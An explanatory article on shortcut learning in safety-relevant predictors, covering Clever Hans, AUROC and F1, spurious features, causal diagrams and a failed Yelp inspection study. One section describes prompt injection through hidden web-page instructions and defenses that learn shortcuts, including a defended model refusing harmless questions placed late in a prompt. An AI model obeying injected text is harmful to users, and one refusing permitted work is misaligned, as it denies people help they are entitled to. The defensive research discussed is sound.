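# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in predictors used for safety decisions

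## Predictors, benchmarks and safety rules

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the collected data but may not elsewhere. The problem matters most for predictors, models that use inputs about a case to score an outcome, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis or that a factory will have a serious accident. Hospitals, police forces and inspectorates use these scores to decide whom to treat first and where to look, so an unnoticed shortcut can send help to the wrong place. Researchers often call the problem the Clever Hans effect. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, applies the name to models that perform well by exploiting features irrelevant to the task.

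### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years training his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. By the summer of 1904, Hans appeared to add, read, spell and work out the day of the week for a given date, and he answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away. Thirteen men, including a circus manager, examined him that September and noticed no signal. They were checking only whether anyone was helping the horse on purpose, and they reported that nobody was. Many readers took the report to mean that Hans could think.

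Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who solved the puzzle, described in *Clever Hans* (1907) how he varied one thing at a time, beginning with what the questioner knew. When Hans had to tap out a number printed on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody present had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right this way, and 29 of 31 when they repeated each problem with the sum known.

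Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. An earlier series with smaller blinders had been much harder to interpret, because in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around the edge. He was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual help.

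Hans relied on movements of the questioner's head. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head made a barely visible upward jerk, and Hans stopped. Questioners made both movements without knowing it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by moving on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

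Hans gave correct answers to strangers as well as to his owner, and nobody cheated. The conclusion that he could calculate was still wrong, because in almost every demonstration he could see someone who knew the answer and respond to their cues. More demonstrations of the same kind would have made the audience more confident without testing whether he could calculate. Pfungst's trials tested this by separating the cue from the correct answer.

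*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Hans to an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. The classifier recognised photographs of horses almost perfectly because many of them carried a copyright tag, but this could not be detected from its accuracy. *All I Hear is Noise* describes a medical case in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and some models for detecting COVID-19 performed as well as before.

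### Training, held-out testing and two scores

Developers build a predictor from past cases. Each case has inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a label, the recorded outcome. Training adjusts the model so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A flexible model can match them closely by fitting accidents of those particular cases, which is called overfitting. Its performance on the training cases is therefore a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

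Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, used data on 20,207 patients from a clinical trial to build models that predicted death within 28 days from fourteen inputs, ten of which were pure noise. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model built on all the data reached 0.815. Models built on small samples, and scored on the same samples, ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

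The usual remedy is held-out testing, in which developers keep some labelled cases out of training and score the finished model on them. A benchmark is a fixed set of such cases that anyone can use to score a predictor, so that different models can be compared on the same cases.

Two scores recur in this field, and a real table of cases makes both easier to follow. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, worked through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or more. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, that cut-off gave these results:

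| ADNEX estimate | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more (advanced surgery) | 414 | 164 |
| Below 10% (conservative surgery) | 20 | 296 |

The F1 score combines two fractions from the table. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model catches, here 414 of 434, or 95%. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either fraction is low:

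F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

The F1 calculation leaves out the 296 women whom the model correctly placed below the cut-off, so adding a thousand more like them would not change F1. The score also depends on which outcome one calls positive. If "benign" is the positive outcome, the same table gives 0.76. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests for a sound measure.

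The AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the share of all possible pairs of one malignant and one benign case in which the malignant case has the higher estimate. Here there are 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs, and ADNEX gives the malignant case the higher estimate in about 91% of them, an AUROC of 0.91. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% cut-off and none would get advanced surgery.

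F1 and AUROC are also not enough to decide whether to use the model. The 10% cut-off implies that operating properly on one cancer is worth nine unneeded advanced operations. Compared with giving all 894 women advanced surgery, ADNEX spares 296 women an operation they do not need and misses 20 cancers. At nine to one, sparing 296 operations is equivalent to operating properly on about 33 cancers, so the model has a net benefit of roughly 13 cancers. If one cancer were worth twenty unneeded operations, the same cut-off would do worse than advanced surgery for everyone, although F1 and AUROC would be unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that good statistical scores are not enough to conclude that a model can guide decisions about surgery.

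Both scores depend only on a model's outputs and the labels, so a model that uses the shape of the tumour and one that uses a mark left by the scanner could have the same four numbers in the table.

### Other places and other years

Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. Developers often split one dataset at random and call the two parts independent, which Collins and colleagues consider a misnomer. A random split therefore does little to reveal distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train and test a predictor and the cases it is later used on. Shift can come from a new population, a new way of measuring the inputs, or better treatment. As surgical techniques improve, more patients survive, and a model built on older records overstates the risk of death.

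External validation tests a finished predictor on data from a place, period or population not used to build it. The ADNEX table comes from such a test. The model's developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women in the table joined a later study between 2015 and 2019. The model still ranked them well by risk, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. Such an error does not change the AUROC, but it matters a good deal for a rule with a fixed 10% threshold. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods, and conclude that nobody can prove a model valid everywhere. They also warn that readers wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for use.

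Hans passed something close to an external validation. Several people who had no part in his training questioned him in von Osten's absence and got correct answers. They gave him the same cue, because people who are waiting for a particular tap tend to lean forward and straighten up in much the same way. Testing on new data exposes a shortcut only if the cue is less strongly linked to the label in that data.

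### Three kinds of safety rule

An operational safety rule is a standing instruction to take an action when a condition is met, such as "inspect every site whose score exceeds 0.7". The consequences of a wrong score depend on the action the rule requires.

Some safety rules determine where inspectors go. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, selects sites for inspection using the injury figures that employers file each year on Form 300A. Its current plan uses the 2023 figures to choose sites with high injury rates and the 2021 to 2023 figures to choose sites where rates are rising. It also includes some sites that reported low rates and some that filed nothing. ASSP's *OSHA Updates Inspection Targeting Program* (2025), written for safety professionals, says that inspectors visit the low-rate sites to check that the data are accurate. A workplace can report few injuries because few happen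 or because they go unrecorded, and a visit can help show which.

Other rules stop or permit an action. US federal regulations (eCFR) include one for certain nuclear facilities. A process may run while it meets a "limiting condition for operation". If a step fails to meet that condition, the operator must shut down that part of the process or follow a remedy that the plant's safety requirements allow.

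A rule can also set an operating limit that applies all the time. US nuclear licences include technical specifications, which the eCFR requires to be derived from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from training material by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the plant's limit is the same.

When a rule uses a predictor's score to select sites for inspection, a false alarm wastes a visit, but the visit gives some evidence about whether the score was right. When a rule stops a process, a false alarm is harder to detect, because nobody sees that the process would have run safely. An error in an operating limit affects every hour of operation, and operators may run close to the limit because they trust it. A predictor that is good enough for choosing inspection sites could therefore be far from good enough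 for setting a pressure limit.

In the examples from OSHA and the nuclear industry, people can also say where the condition came from. An inspector can check the count behind an injury rate against the workplace, and an engineer can trace a pressure limit back to an analysis of the plant. A cut-off on a trained model's output may have no similar count or analysis behind it.

### What a rule needs from a predictor

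A predictor may match or beat the best score on a benchmark without anyone knowing why. In that case, its developers cannot describe the model mechanism, meaning which inputs the predictor uses and how it combines them. They may know just as little about the hazard mechanism, the causal process that produces the harm. A proposal for a safety rule that acts on the predictor's score still deserves serious consideration, because the model may be detecting a real warning sign that specialists missed, and rejecting the rule could leave preventable accidents to happen. But a strong record of correct answers doesn't show how they were produced. Von Osten's horse, Clever Hans, had such a record in arithmetic because he responded to unintentional cues from the people watching him.

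For the rule to work, three things must be true, whether or not anyone can explain the predictor:

1. The predictor tracks the harm and not merely the record of it. Imagine two factories with twenty serious injuries each, one of which records eighteen and the other six. A model that matches the records perfectly will rate the first factory three times as dangerous, and a benchmark made from the same records will mark that answer correct.

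2. It goes on tracking the harm once the rule is in force. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number he liked as soon as he knew which movement mattered. An employer who learns that filed injury reports raise a site's score has a reason to file fewer of them, and even where nobody tries to influence the score, equipment, staff and patients change.

3. The action that the score triggers does some good. The reckoning for ADNEX took it as given that advanced surgery helps women with cancer. A model may pick out exactly the sites where accidents will happen while the inspections that follow prevent none of them, and a benchmark that holds only cases and labels cannot reveal this.

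## What a shortcut is and what it is not

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as everyday use. A decision rule is the procedure a model follows to get from an input to an answer. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, followed the rule of stopping when the questioner's head jerked, which worked as long as he could see someone who knew the answer.

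To illustrate the definition, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned to sort by position. A rule based on shape would also have scored well on the original kind of picture, as would a rule based on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The researchers therefore could not tell from those scores alone which rule the network had learned.

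Most people would say that shape was the intended solution, but nothing in the training pictures shows this. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Researchers have since tried to define more exactly how shape differs from position.

### The formal definition

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. If y is the outcome, their two conditions amount to this:

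In training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

In use: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

P(y | core) is the probability of the outcome given only the core part. Adding the spurious part improves predictions on the training data, but not when the predictor is in use. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious part.

A hypothetical model predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using cloudy lungs as the core part of the image and a hospital's watermark as the spurious part. Among training patients with cloudy lungs, 80% of those with the watermark have COVID-19, compared with 40% of those without it, so the watermark adds information that the lungs do not give. Where the model is later used, 60% of patients with cloudy lungs have COVID-19, with or without the watermark. If the model kept the training figures, it would overestimate the risk for patients with cloudy lungs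 and the watermark and underestimate it for those with cloudy lungs alone.

Tanaka and colleagues found a real example of a shortcut in models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms compare candidate solutions only by rank, so stretching the gaps between the solutions' values does not change how they search. One model used measurements that partly depended on those gaps. Its R², the share of variation its predictions explain, was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on stretched versions with the same correct answers. A model that used only measurements unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both.

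The formula defines "spurious" more narrowly than ordinary usage does. A watermark that still weakly predicted the label at a new hospital would not count as spurious, even though a model that relied on it as heavily as before would still make mistakes. Looser definitions are more practical. A core feature is an input that people expect to have the same relation to the outcome wherever they use the predictor. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but need not hold in use. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious correlation and succeeds on the benchmark. The watermark is therefore not a shortcut, and a model that ignores it has not learned a shortcut from it.

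### A causal diagram

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) uses a causal diagram to explain why a link would disappear, which the formula does not do. In the diagram, an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the chance of B.

Their example is also a COVID-19 model, trained on X-rays from four hospitals. One arrow runs from COVID-19 to lung opacity, the cloudy patches on an X-ray, because the infection changes the lungs. Another runs from COVID-19 to the watermark, because infected patients are more likely to go to certain hospitals and each hospital marks its X-rays differently. No arrow runs from COVID-19 to the number of ribs, because the infection does not affect it.

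At a fifth hospital that uses no watermark, the arrow to lung opacity remains but the arrow to the watermark disappears. Bellamy and colleagues call a feature a shortcut feature if at least one open path (an unblocked chain of arrows in the diagram) connects it to the outcome in training but is absent where the predictor is used. The path need not start at the disease. The feature and the outcome might share a cause only in the training hospitals, or the feature might affect the outcome only there.

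Lung opacity and the watermark are both effects of COVID-19 in this diagram, and both predict it in the training data. A model cannot learn from those data which link will last. Someone who knows how hospitals mark their X-rays has to make that judgment, and can then crop the marks out. This is harder with scanners, because machines from different manufacturers leave traces that people cannot see. Bellamy and colleagues admit that their classification is informal, since they do not say how much a path can change and still count as the same.

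### Links from the world and links from the sample

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation as a link between the answer and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its taxonomy separates two origins, illustrated with a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often in the world, so the link between background and label is world-induced. If the only signed photographs in the collection happen to show waterbirds, the link between signature and label is sampling-induced. A more representative collection would remove the second link but not the first. People can also create links deliberately, as when an attacker adds a coloured patch to some training images so that the patch later triggers a chosen answer.

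The taxonomy also groups methods for finding shortcuts by whether they use performance, altered inputs, explanations of the model or causal analysis, and it groups remedies by whether they change the data, the model or its use.

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, another survey (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), defines a spurious correlation as one between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues reject an earlier version of this definition because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. They are right about the signatures. If every waterbird photograph has a signature and no landbird photograph does, the signature predicts the label perfectly, and the collection contains no counterexample that could reveal the problem.

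### Overfitting, leakage, confounding and label bias

Overfitting is the easiest of these to tell from a shortcut, because an overfitted model does worse on held-out cases. Some of the small-sample models that Collins and colleagues built had near-perfect scores that would have fallen on new patients from the same trial. The star-and-moon network, by contrast, did well on new pictures of the same kind even though it had learned the wrong rule.

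Leakage is information in the training or test data that nobody will have when they need the prediction. For example, a sepsis model's inputs might include antibiotic orders that doctors write after recognising sepsis. The link between these orders and sepsis may hold in every hospital, in which case testing the model on another hospital's complete records would not reveal the problem. But when a doctor needs an early warning, the order has not yet been written. A model that relies on the orders has learned a shortcut, and developers can find it by checking when each input enters the record.

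Leakage can also come from the way developers divide the data. Tanaka and colleagues describe work by Petelin and Cenikj on a benchmark whose training and test sets contained variants of the same mathematical functions. The resulting score measured how well a model recognised the functions and overstated how well it chose algorithms.

Confounding occurs when a third factor causes both the feature and the outcome. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness therefore predicts the tidal range, although neither affects the other. Because this link is stable, it is a case of confounding without a shortcut. The watermark can produce a shortcut without confounding, because the chain runs from the disease through the hospital to the mark,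 with no common cause. Machine learning papers often use "confounder" for any shortcut feature, but Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for its causal meaning.

Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome, or proxy label, and the true outcome that differs between groups or places. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a review of disease monitoring through sewage, describes how it can arise. More clinical testing raises the number of reported cases without changing how much virus people shed into the sewers. A model trained to match reported cases may therefore learn how much testing takes place instead of how the disease spreads. The amount of testing is a good input for predicting reported cases, so the model would be wrong only about infections, and external validation against reported cases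 elsewhere could miss the error.

### Hospital identity

Some features fit these definitions less neatly. Knowing which hospital took an X-ray helps predict whether the patient has pneumonia, because some hospitals see much more pneumonia than others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. The hospital's identity and its pneumonia rate were enough for reasonably good predictions, but the classifier did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

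*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* restates Bellamy and colleagues' idea so that any site-specific predictor associated with the outcome counts as a shortcut, and calls for removing it before training. By that definition, hospital identity is always a shortcut feature. The original wording is more careful, because whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model. If the same hospitals use it and their pneumonia rates stay the same, hospital identity still predicts pneumonia.

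Whether a feature is a shortcut depends partly on what the prediction is for. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and 300 patients have pneumonia at one and 20 at the other. A model that knows only the hospital reaches an AUROC of 0.76 on all 2,000 patients. The model could help a regional planner decide where to send nurses. Within either hospital, every patient gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5, so the model cannot help a doctor decide whom to see first, and the pooled AUROC is misleading for that purpose.

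Deleting the hospital's name might not solve this. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* examined data from many hospitals and found that the hospital affected the distribution of all fourteen input features, directly or indirectly. The features it affected directly included age, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory tests. A model can therefore infer the hospital from inputs that doctors would consider relevant.

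### A tag for untrusted text

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, often read text from several sources at once, such as a developer's instructions, a user's question and a web page. An attacker can hide instructions in the web page, a technique called prompt injection. Developers can respond by tagging text from web pages as untrusted. The tag is informative about risk, but whether a model should rely on it depends on the decision being made.

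The source of an instruction matters when a model has to decide whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction a level of authority, and *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building labels of origin into the model so that text from a source without authority cannot direct it. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to tell a developer's text from a user's often relied instead on the type of task and how close the text was to the beginning of the input. These cues were shortcuts because the models were meant to use the markers of origin.

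The same kind of marker can be spurious when the question is whether a request is harmful. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies role markers and other standard formatting as spurious because they accompany refusals in the training data but do not determine what the user intends. When the researchers removed the formatting and kept the request, the models' defences weakened.

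Position in the text can cause the opposite error. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained to resist prompt injection refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before that training, the figures were 0.5% and 4%. The researchers attribute the change to training examples in which attacks often came late in the prompt. A detector trained on examples where every attack and no harmless text carried an "untrusted" tag could similarly flag every ordinary web page with that tag.

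The tag also has to be hard to forge. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an origin that is only stated in the text from one established outside it, for instance with a code that requires a secret key. If an attacker can write the tag, it no longer identifies the text's origin, so a tag that is a core feature in one system can be useless in another.

### A symptom that is not a cause

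Lung opacity does not cause COVID-19, but Bellamy and colleagues count it as a non-shortcut feature because they expect the infection to affect lungs the same way in every hospital. A rule against all non-causal features would exclude most of what doctors use to diagnose disease.

Predicting an outcome from its causes may still be safer on average than predicting it from its consequences. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* compared the two approaches using partly simulated patient data, and the cause-based models held up better in new settings. This is a reason to check symptoms carefully, but the simulations covered only one condition, and we can't tell from a general tendency whether a particular symptom is stable.

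It is harder to say whether a pacemaker is a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, a study of chest X-rays, a model used pacemakers as well as the heart to detect an enlarged heart. The study describes the link as medically understandable but not causal. The link might hold in many hospitals and still be of little help in finding patients with undiagnosed heart disease, since someone with a pacemaker has already had cardiac treatment.

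### Whether a feature can be spurious by itself

Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine learning papers used the idea of spuriousness. Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. More often, papers objected to a correlation because it would not generalise (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80) or was not one a human would use (53), and some gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a relation between the data and what researchers expect of a model. They also point out that no correlation holds under every change in the data, so it makes little sense to say that one "generalises" without saying where.

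The opposing view is that whether a feature is spurious does not depend on what anyone wants from it. In statistics, for example, a spurious correlation is usually one that is not causal. This definition is useful when someone intervenes. Night brightness predicts the tide well until engineers build a barrier that holds the water back. A safety rule is also an intervention, so a predictor that relies on non-causal links may stop working because people act on it. But the causal definition is a poor test of what will predict well. It wrongly rejects night brightness, which is reliable along an open coast, and wrongly allows the watermark, which is an effect of the disease in the training hospitals.

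Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, offer a different version of the opposing view. They call a feature core if it has the same value in two cases exactly when the two cases have the same true label. They prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature, whatever the model. This definition works well for one of their examples, in which a model must sort coloured digits into those below five and the rest. Wherever the model is used, the digit determines the correct label and the colour does not. Predictors of sepsis or factory accidents rarely have an input that determines the label. Even lung opacity, a useful symptom of COVID-19, would not count as core, because it has other causes.

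The relational view therefore fits these predictors better, because "spurious" describes a feature together with a place and a purpose of use. Once someone has named the hospitals and the decision, whether the watermark helps to predict COVID-19 there is a factual question, and experts can be wrong about it. A feature can also look strange to a specialist without being spurious. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine and other safety-critical work, people may want a model to do better than humans, and such a model may well use signs that no human has noticed.

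A predictor can therefore acquire a shortcut without any change to the model. A hospital changes which of the model's inputs are spurious when it buys new scanners, or when it starts using the scores to choose patients for treatment instead of to plan staffing.

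## How a benchmark score can reward a shortcut

Suppose a safety agency wants a predictor to identify dangerous factories and has records of 10,000 factories, half of them dangerous. One input, the condition of the machinery, gives the right answer for 90% of factories wherever the agency looks. Another input, the office that handled the file, matches the label in 95% of the records because one of the agency's two offices happened to handle most of the dangerous factories. The agency then reorganises and assigns each factory to an office at random, after which the office matches the label only 50% of the time.

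Before the reorganisation, the agency trains its models on 8,000 of the records and holds out the other 2,000 at random. Because the same two offices handled both sets, the office is as good a cue in the held-out records as in the training records:

| Rule | Held-out records | After the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the condition of the machinery | 90% right | 90% right |
| Follow the office | 95% right | 50% right |

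Anyone who chooses by benchmark score will choose the office rule and end up with a predictor no better than a coin toss. A larger held-out set would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule. The office rule gets about 100 more answers right than the machinery rule on 2,000 records, and about 1,000 more on 20,000.

Giving the model both inputs does not help either. If their errors are independent, the two inputs point to different answers for about 14% of the records, and the office is correct for roughly two thirds of those. The most accurate model for these records therefore uses the office whenever the two differ, so adding the machinery does not change its yes-or-no answers. After the reorganisation, the two inputs differ for about half of all factories, and the machinery is correct for about nine in ten of those.

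The machinery rule would get the best benchmark score only if more than a ninth of the test cases came from after the reorganisation. To expose the shortcut, a benchmark needs enough cases in which the cue does not match the label, and a random split of old records cannot supply them. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about very large image collections. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so a model can do well by detecting grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not change this.

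### Why training finds such cues

In the factory example, the cue was more accurate than the core feature on the collected data, but models can also rely on a cue when the core feature is just as accurate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Every training example in one class joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and every example in the other joined a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either picture alone was enough to identify the class every time. The networks used only the digit, which is much simpler to recognise, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, combinations of several networks and training on deliberately altered images all gave the same result.

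Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. A small linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows how it can arise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives such a model a core feature that always matches the label and a cue that matches it with probability α. Each feature also has a strength, the size of the number by which it enters the input: β_c for the core feature and β_s for the cue. Training favours the cue when

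β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The cue pushes its weight in the right direction in a share α of cases and in the wrong direction in the rest, for a net push of 2α − 1. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the net push is 0.9, and the cue outweighs the core feature when it is more than about 1.11 times as strong, even though the core feature is never wrong. A bright mark in the corner of a scan could easily be that much stronger than a faint shadow on a lung. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) also studies linear models and explains why they rely on spurious cues even in tasks that look easy enough to learn properly.

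Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general account, in which learning resembles writing the shortest possible message. The message must let someone who has only the inputs recover all the labels, so it has to describe a rule and then correct the rule's mistakes. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, its expected length is

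L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training cases and D is the number of extra bits per case that an imperfect rule costs. Suppose a cue takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per case, while a core feature takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.2. The cue gives the shorter message up to 3,000 cases, and the core feature gives the shorter one after that. In this situation, more data removes the shortcut.

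More data can also lead a model to use a shortcut. Suppose each hospital marks its scans with its own set of patterns, and the patterns predict the label better than the disease does. Describing all the patterns takes more bits than it saves until there are enough scans, and the theory predicts that the model will then start to use them. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of digits to which they had added a misleading colour and a set of watermarks, and neural networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. However, they designed those images to fit the theory, and nobody can count the bits needed to describe a real hospital's cues as precisely.

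The factory example is worse than either case. The rule based on the office is simpler than the one based on the machinery and more accurate on the old records, so no number of old records would make the machinery rule the better choice.

The training algorithm also affects the result. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, with a newer method called Muon on pictures of digits that contained a spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned the digit and the pixel together. A developer who does not know how strong the cues are cannot tell in advance which method is safer.

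### Equal scores, different rules

If the office had matched the label in 90% of the old records, the two rules would have tied on the benchmark, and the agency would have had no way to choose between them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many predictors with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from cases like the original factory example, in which the shortcut scores higher.

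Researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and code, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers had almost identical scores on the standard test, but their scores differed much more on altered images. Similarly, models that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina had matching test scores but performed differently on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Developers often treat models with matching scores as interchangeable. An agency that validates a predictor, then retrains it on the same records and gets the same score, may have a predictor that behaves quite differently in use.

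Later research has found that models with higher benchmark scores can do worse when a shortcut becomes less reliable. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with models trained on coloured digits and tested on new digits whose colour was a less reliable cue. Models that scored higher on the original data also scored higher on the new digits when few of the training labels were wrong, but scored lower when many were wrong. This reversal disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Records of accidents, crimes and diagnoses contain many wrong labels, so a developer who keeps training until the score stops rising may be making the predictor worse.

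### A sample that made prediction look easy

Seattle's health inspectors visit each restaurant once or twice a year and give it penalty points for violations. In 2013, Jun Seok Kang and colleagues reported that they could identify unhygienic restaurants from customer reviews on Yelp, and that the words in the reviews predicted better than the restaurants' inspection records. The result got wide press coverage. Health departments in several large American cities were also testing Yelp or Twitter posts as a guide to where to send inspectors.

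Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, tried for three months to reproduce the result and failed. They succeeded once the original researchers shared their code, which also showed how the original study had chosen its cases. The full data covered about 13,000 inspections of 1,756 restaurants and 152,000 reviews. The original study had trained and tested its models on 612 of those inspections.

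The 612 inspections included all 306 with more than 50 penalty points, the worst 2.3%, and another 306 drawn from those with none. The study left out every restaurant in between, which was 63% of the data. Altenburger and Ho compare this to predicting students' grades after removing everyone except straight-A students and dropouts.

The study took the 306 clean inspections in file order, and the file was sorted by restaurant and cuisine, so they were not a random sample. As a result, 72% of them were repeat inspections of restaurants that appeared more than once, compared with the 12% expected from a random draw. The study tested its models by cross-validation, which divides the cases into ten parts and holds out each part in turn, so the same clean restaurant could easily appear in both the training and the test data. A model could then learn that reviews containing "Chipotle" belong to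 a clean restaurant, and classify the held-out inspections correctly by recognising the restaurant.

Altenburger and Ho first changed only the selection of clean inspections, drawing 306 at random. Accuracy using review text dropped from 83% to 69%, slightly below the 71% achieved using inspection history on the same cases. This drop is the best evidence of a shortcut, because the change removed only the repetition, and the task was still to separate the worst restaurants from spotless ones.

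They then tested the models on all 13,000 inspections. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, since calling every restaurant clean would be right almost 98% of the time. They instead used class-averaged accuracy, which averages the share of unhygienic restaurants the model catches and the share of other restaurants it correctly clears. Guessing gives 50%. The model using review text scored 62%, and the one using inspection history scored 67%. Some of this further drop occurs because a restaurant with 55 points is harder to tell from one with 45 than from a spotless one, which has nothing to do with shortcuts.

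A final analysis dropped the 50-point cut-off and predicted the number of penalty points at 12,613 routine inspections. A model using inspection history, cuisine and postcode had a mean squared error of 183.6, and adding the Yelp data raised this slightly to 185.7. Predicting the average score for every restaurant gave an error of about 222. The typical error was between 13 and 14 points for the best model and about 15 for the simple average, so none of these methods predicted the scores well.

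The 50-point cut-off also did not correspond to any decision Seattle makes. The city requires a second inspection when a restaurant gets more than 35 points for critical violations, and closes it when it gets more than 90. Even if the model had really been 83% accurate at 50 points, an official would not have known how well it would perform at either threshold.

Altenburger and Ho acknowledge that a better method of analysing the reviews might find more useful information in them. A more careful study of New York, *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), has since found some. Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas matched Yelp reviews to city inspections from 2010 to 2016 and predicted each of the 20 most common violations separately. They kept all inspections of a restaurant in the same part of the data, so no model could score well by recognising a restaurant it had seen in training. They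 also adjusted for cuisine when identifying words that signal a violation. Sushi restaurants are more likely to be cited for food that is not cold enough, so without the adjustment the word "sushi" could have looked like a warning sign.

With these precautions, the models reached AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the reviews to the letter grade on the restaurant's door raised the AUROC by 0.13 for hot food kept too cool, 0.10 for contaminated food, 0.08 for live cockroaches and 0.02 for surfaces made of the wrong material. The predictive words also made sense, such as "roach" for cockroaches and "nauseous" for food at the wrong temperature. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Marketing Science*, reports that reviews are good at revealing problems that customers can see or smell,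 but poor at revealing others.

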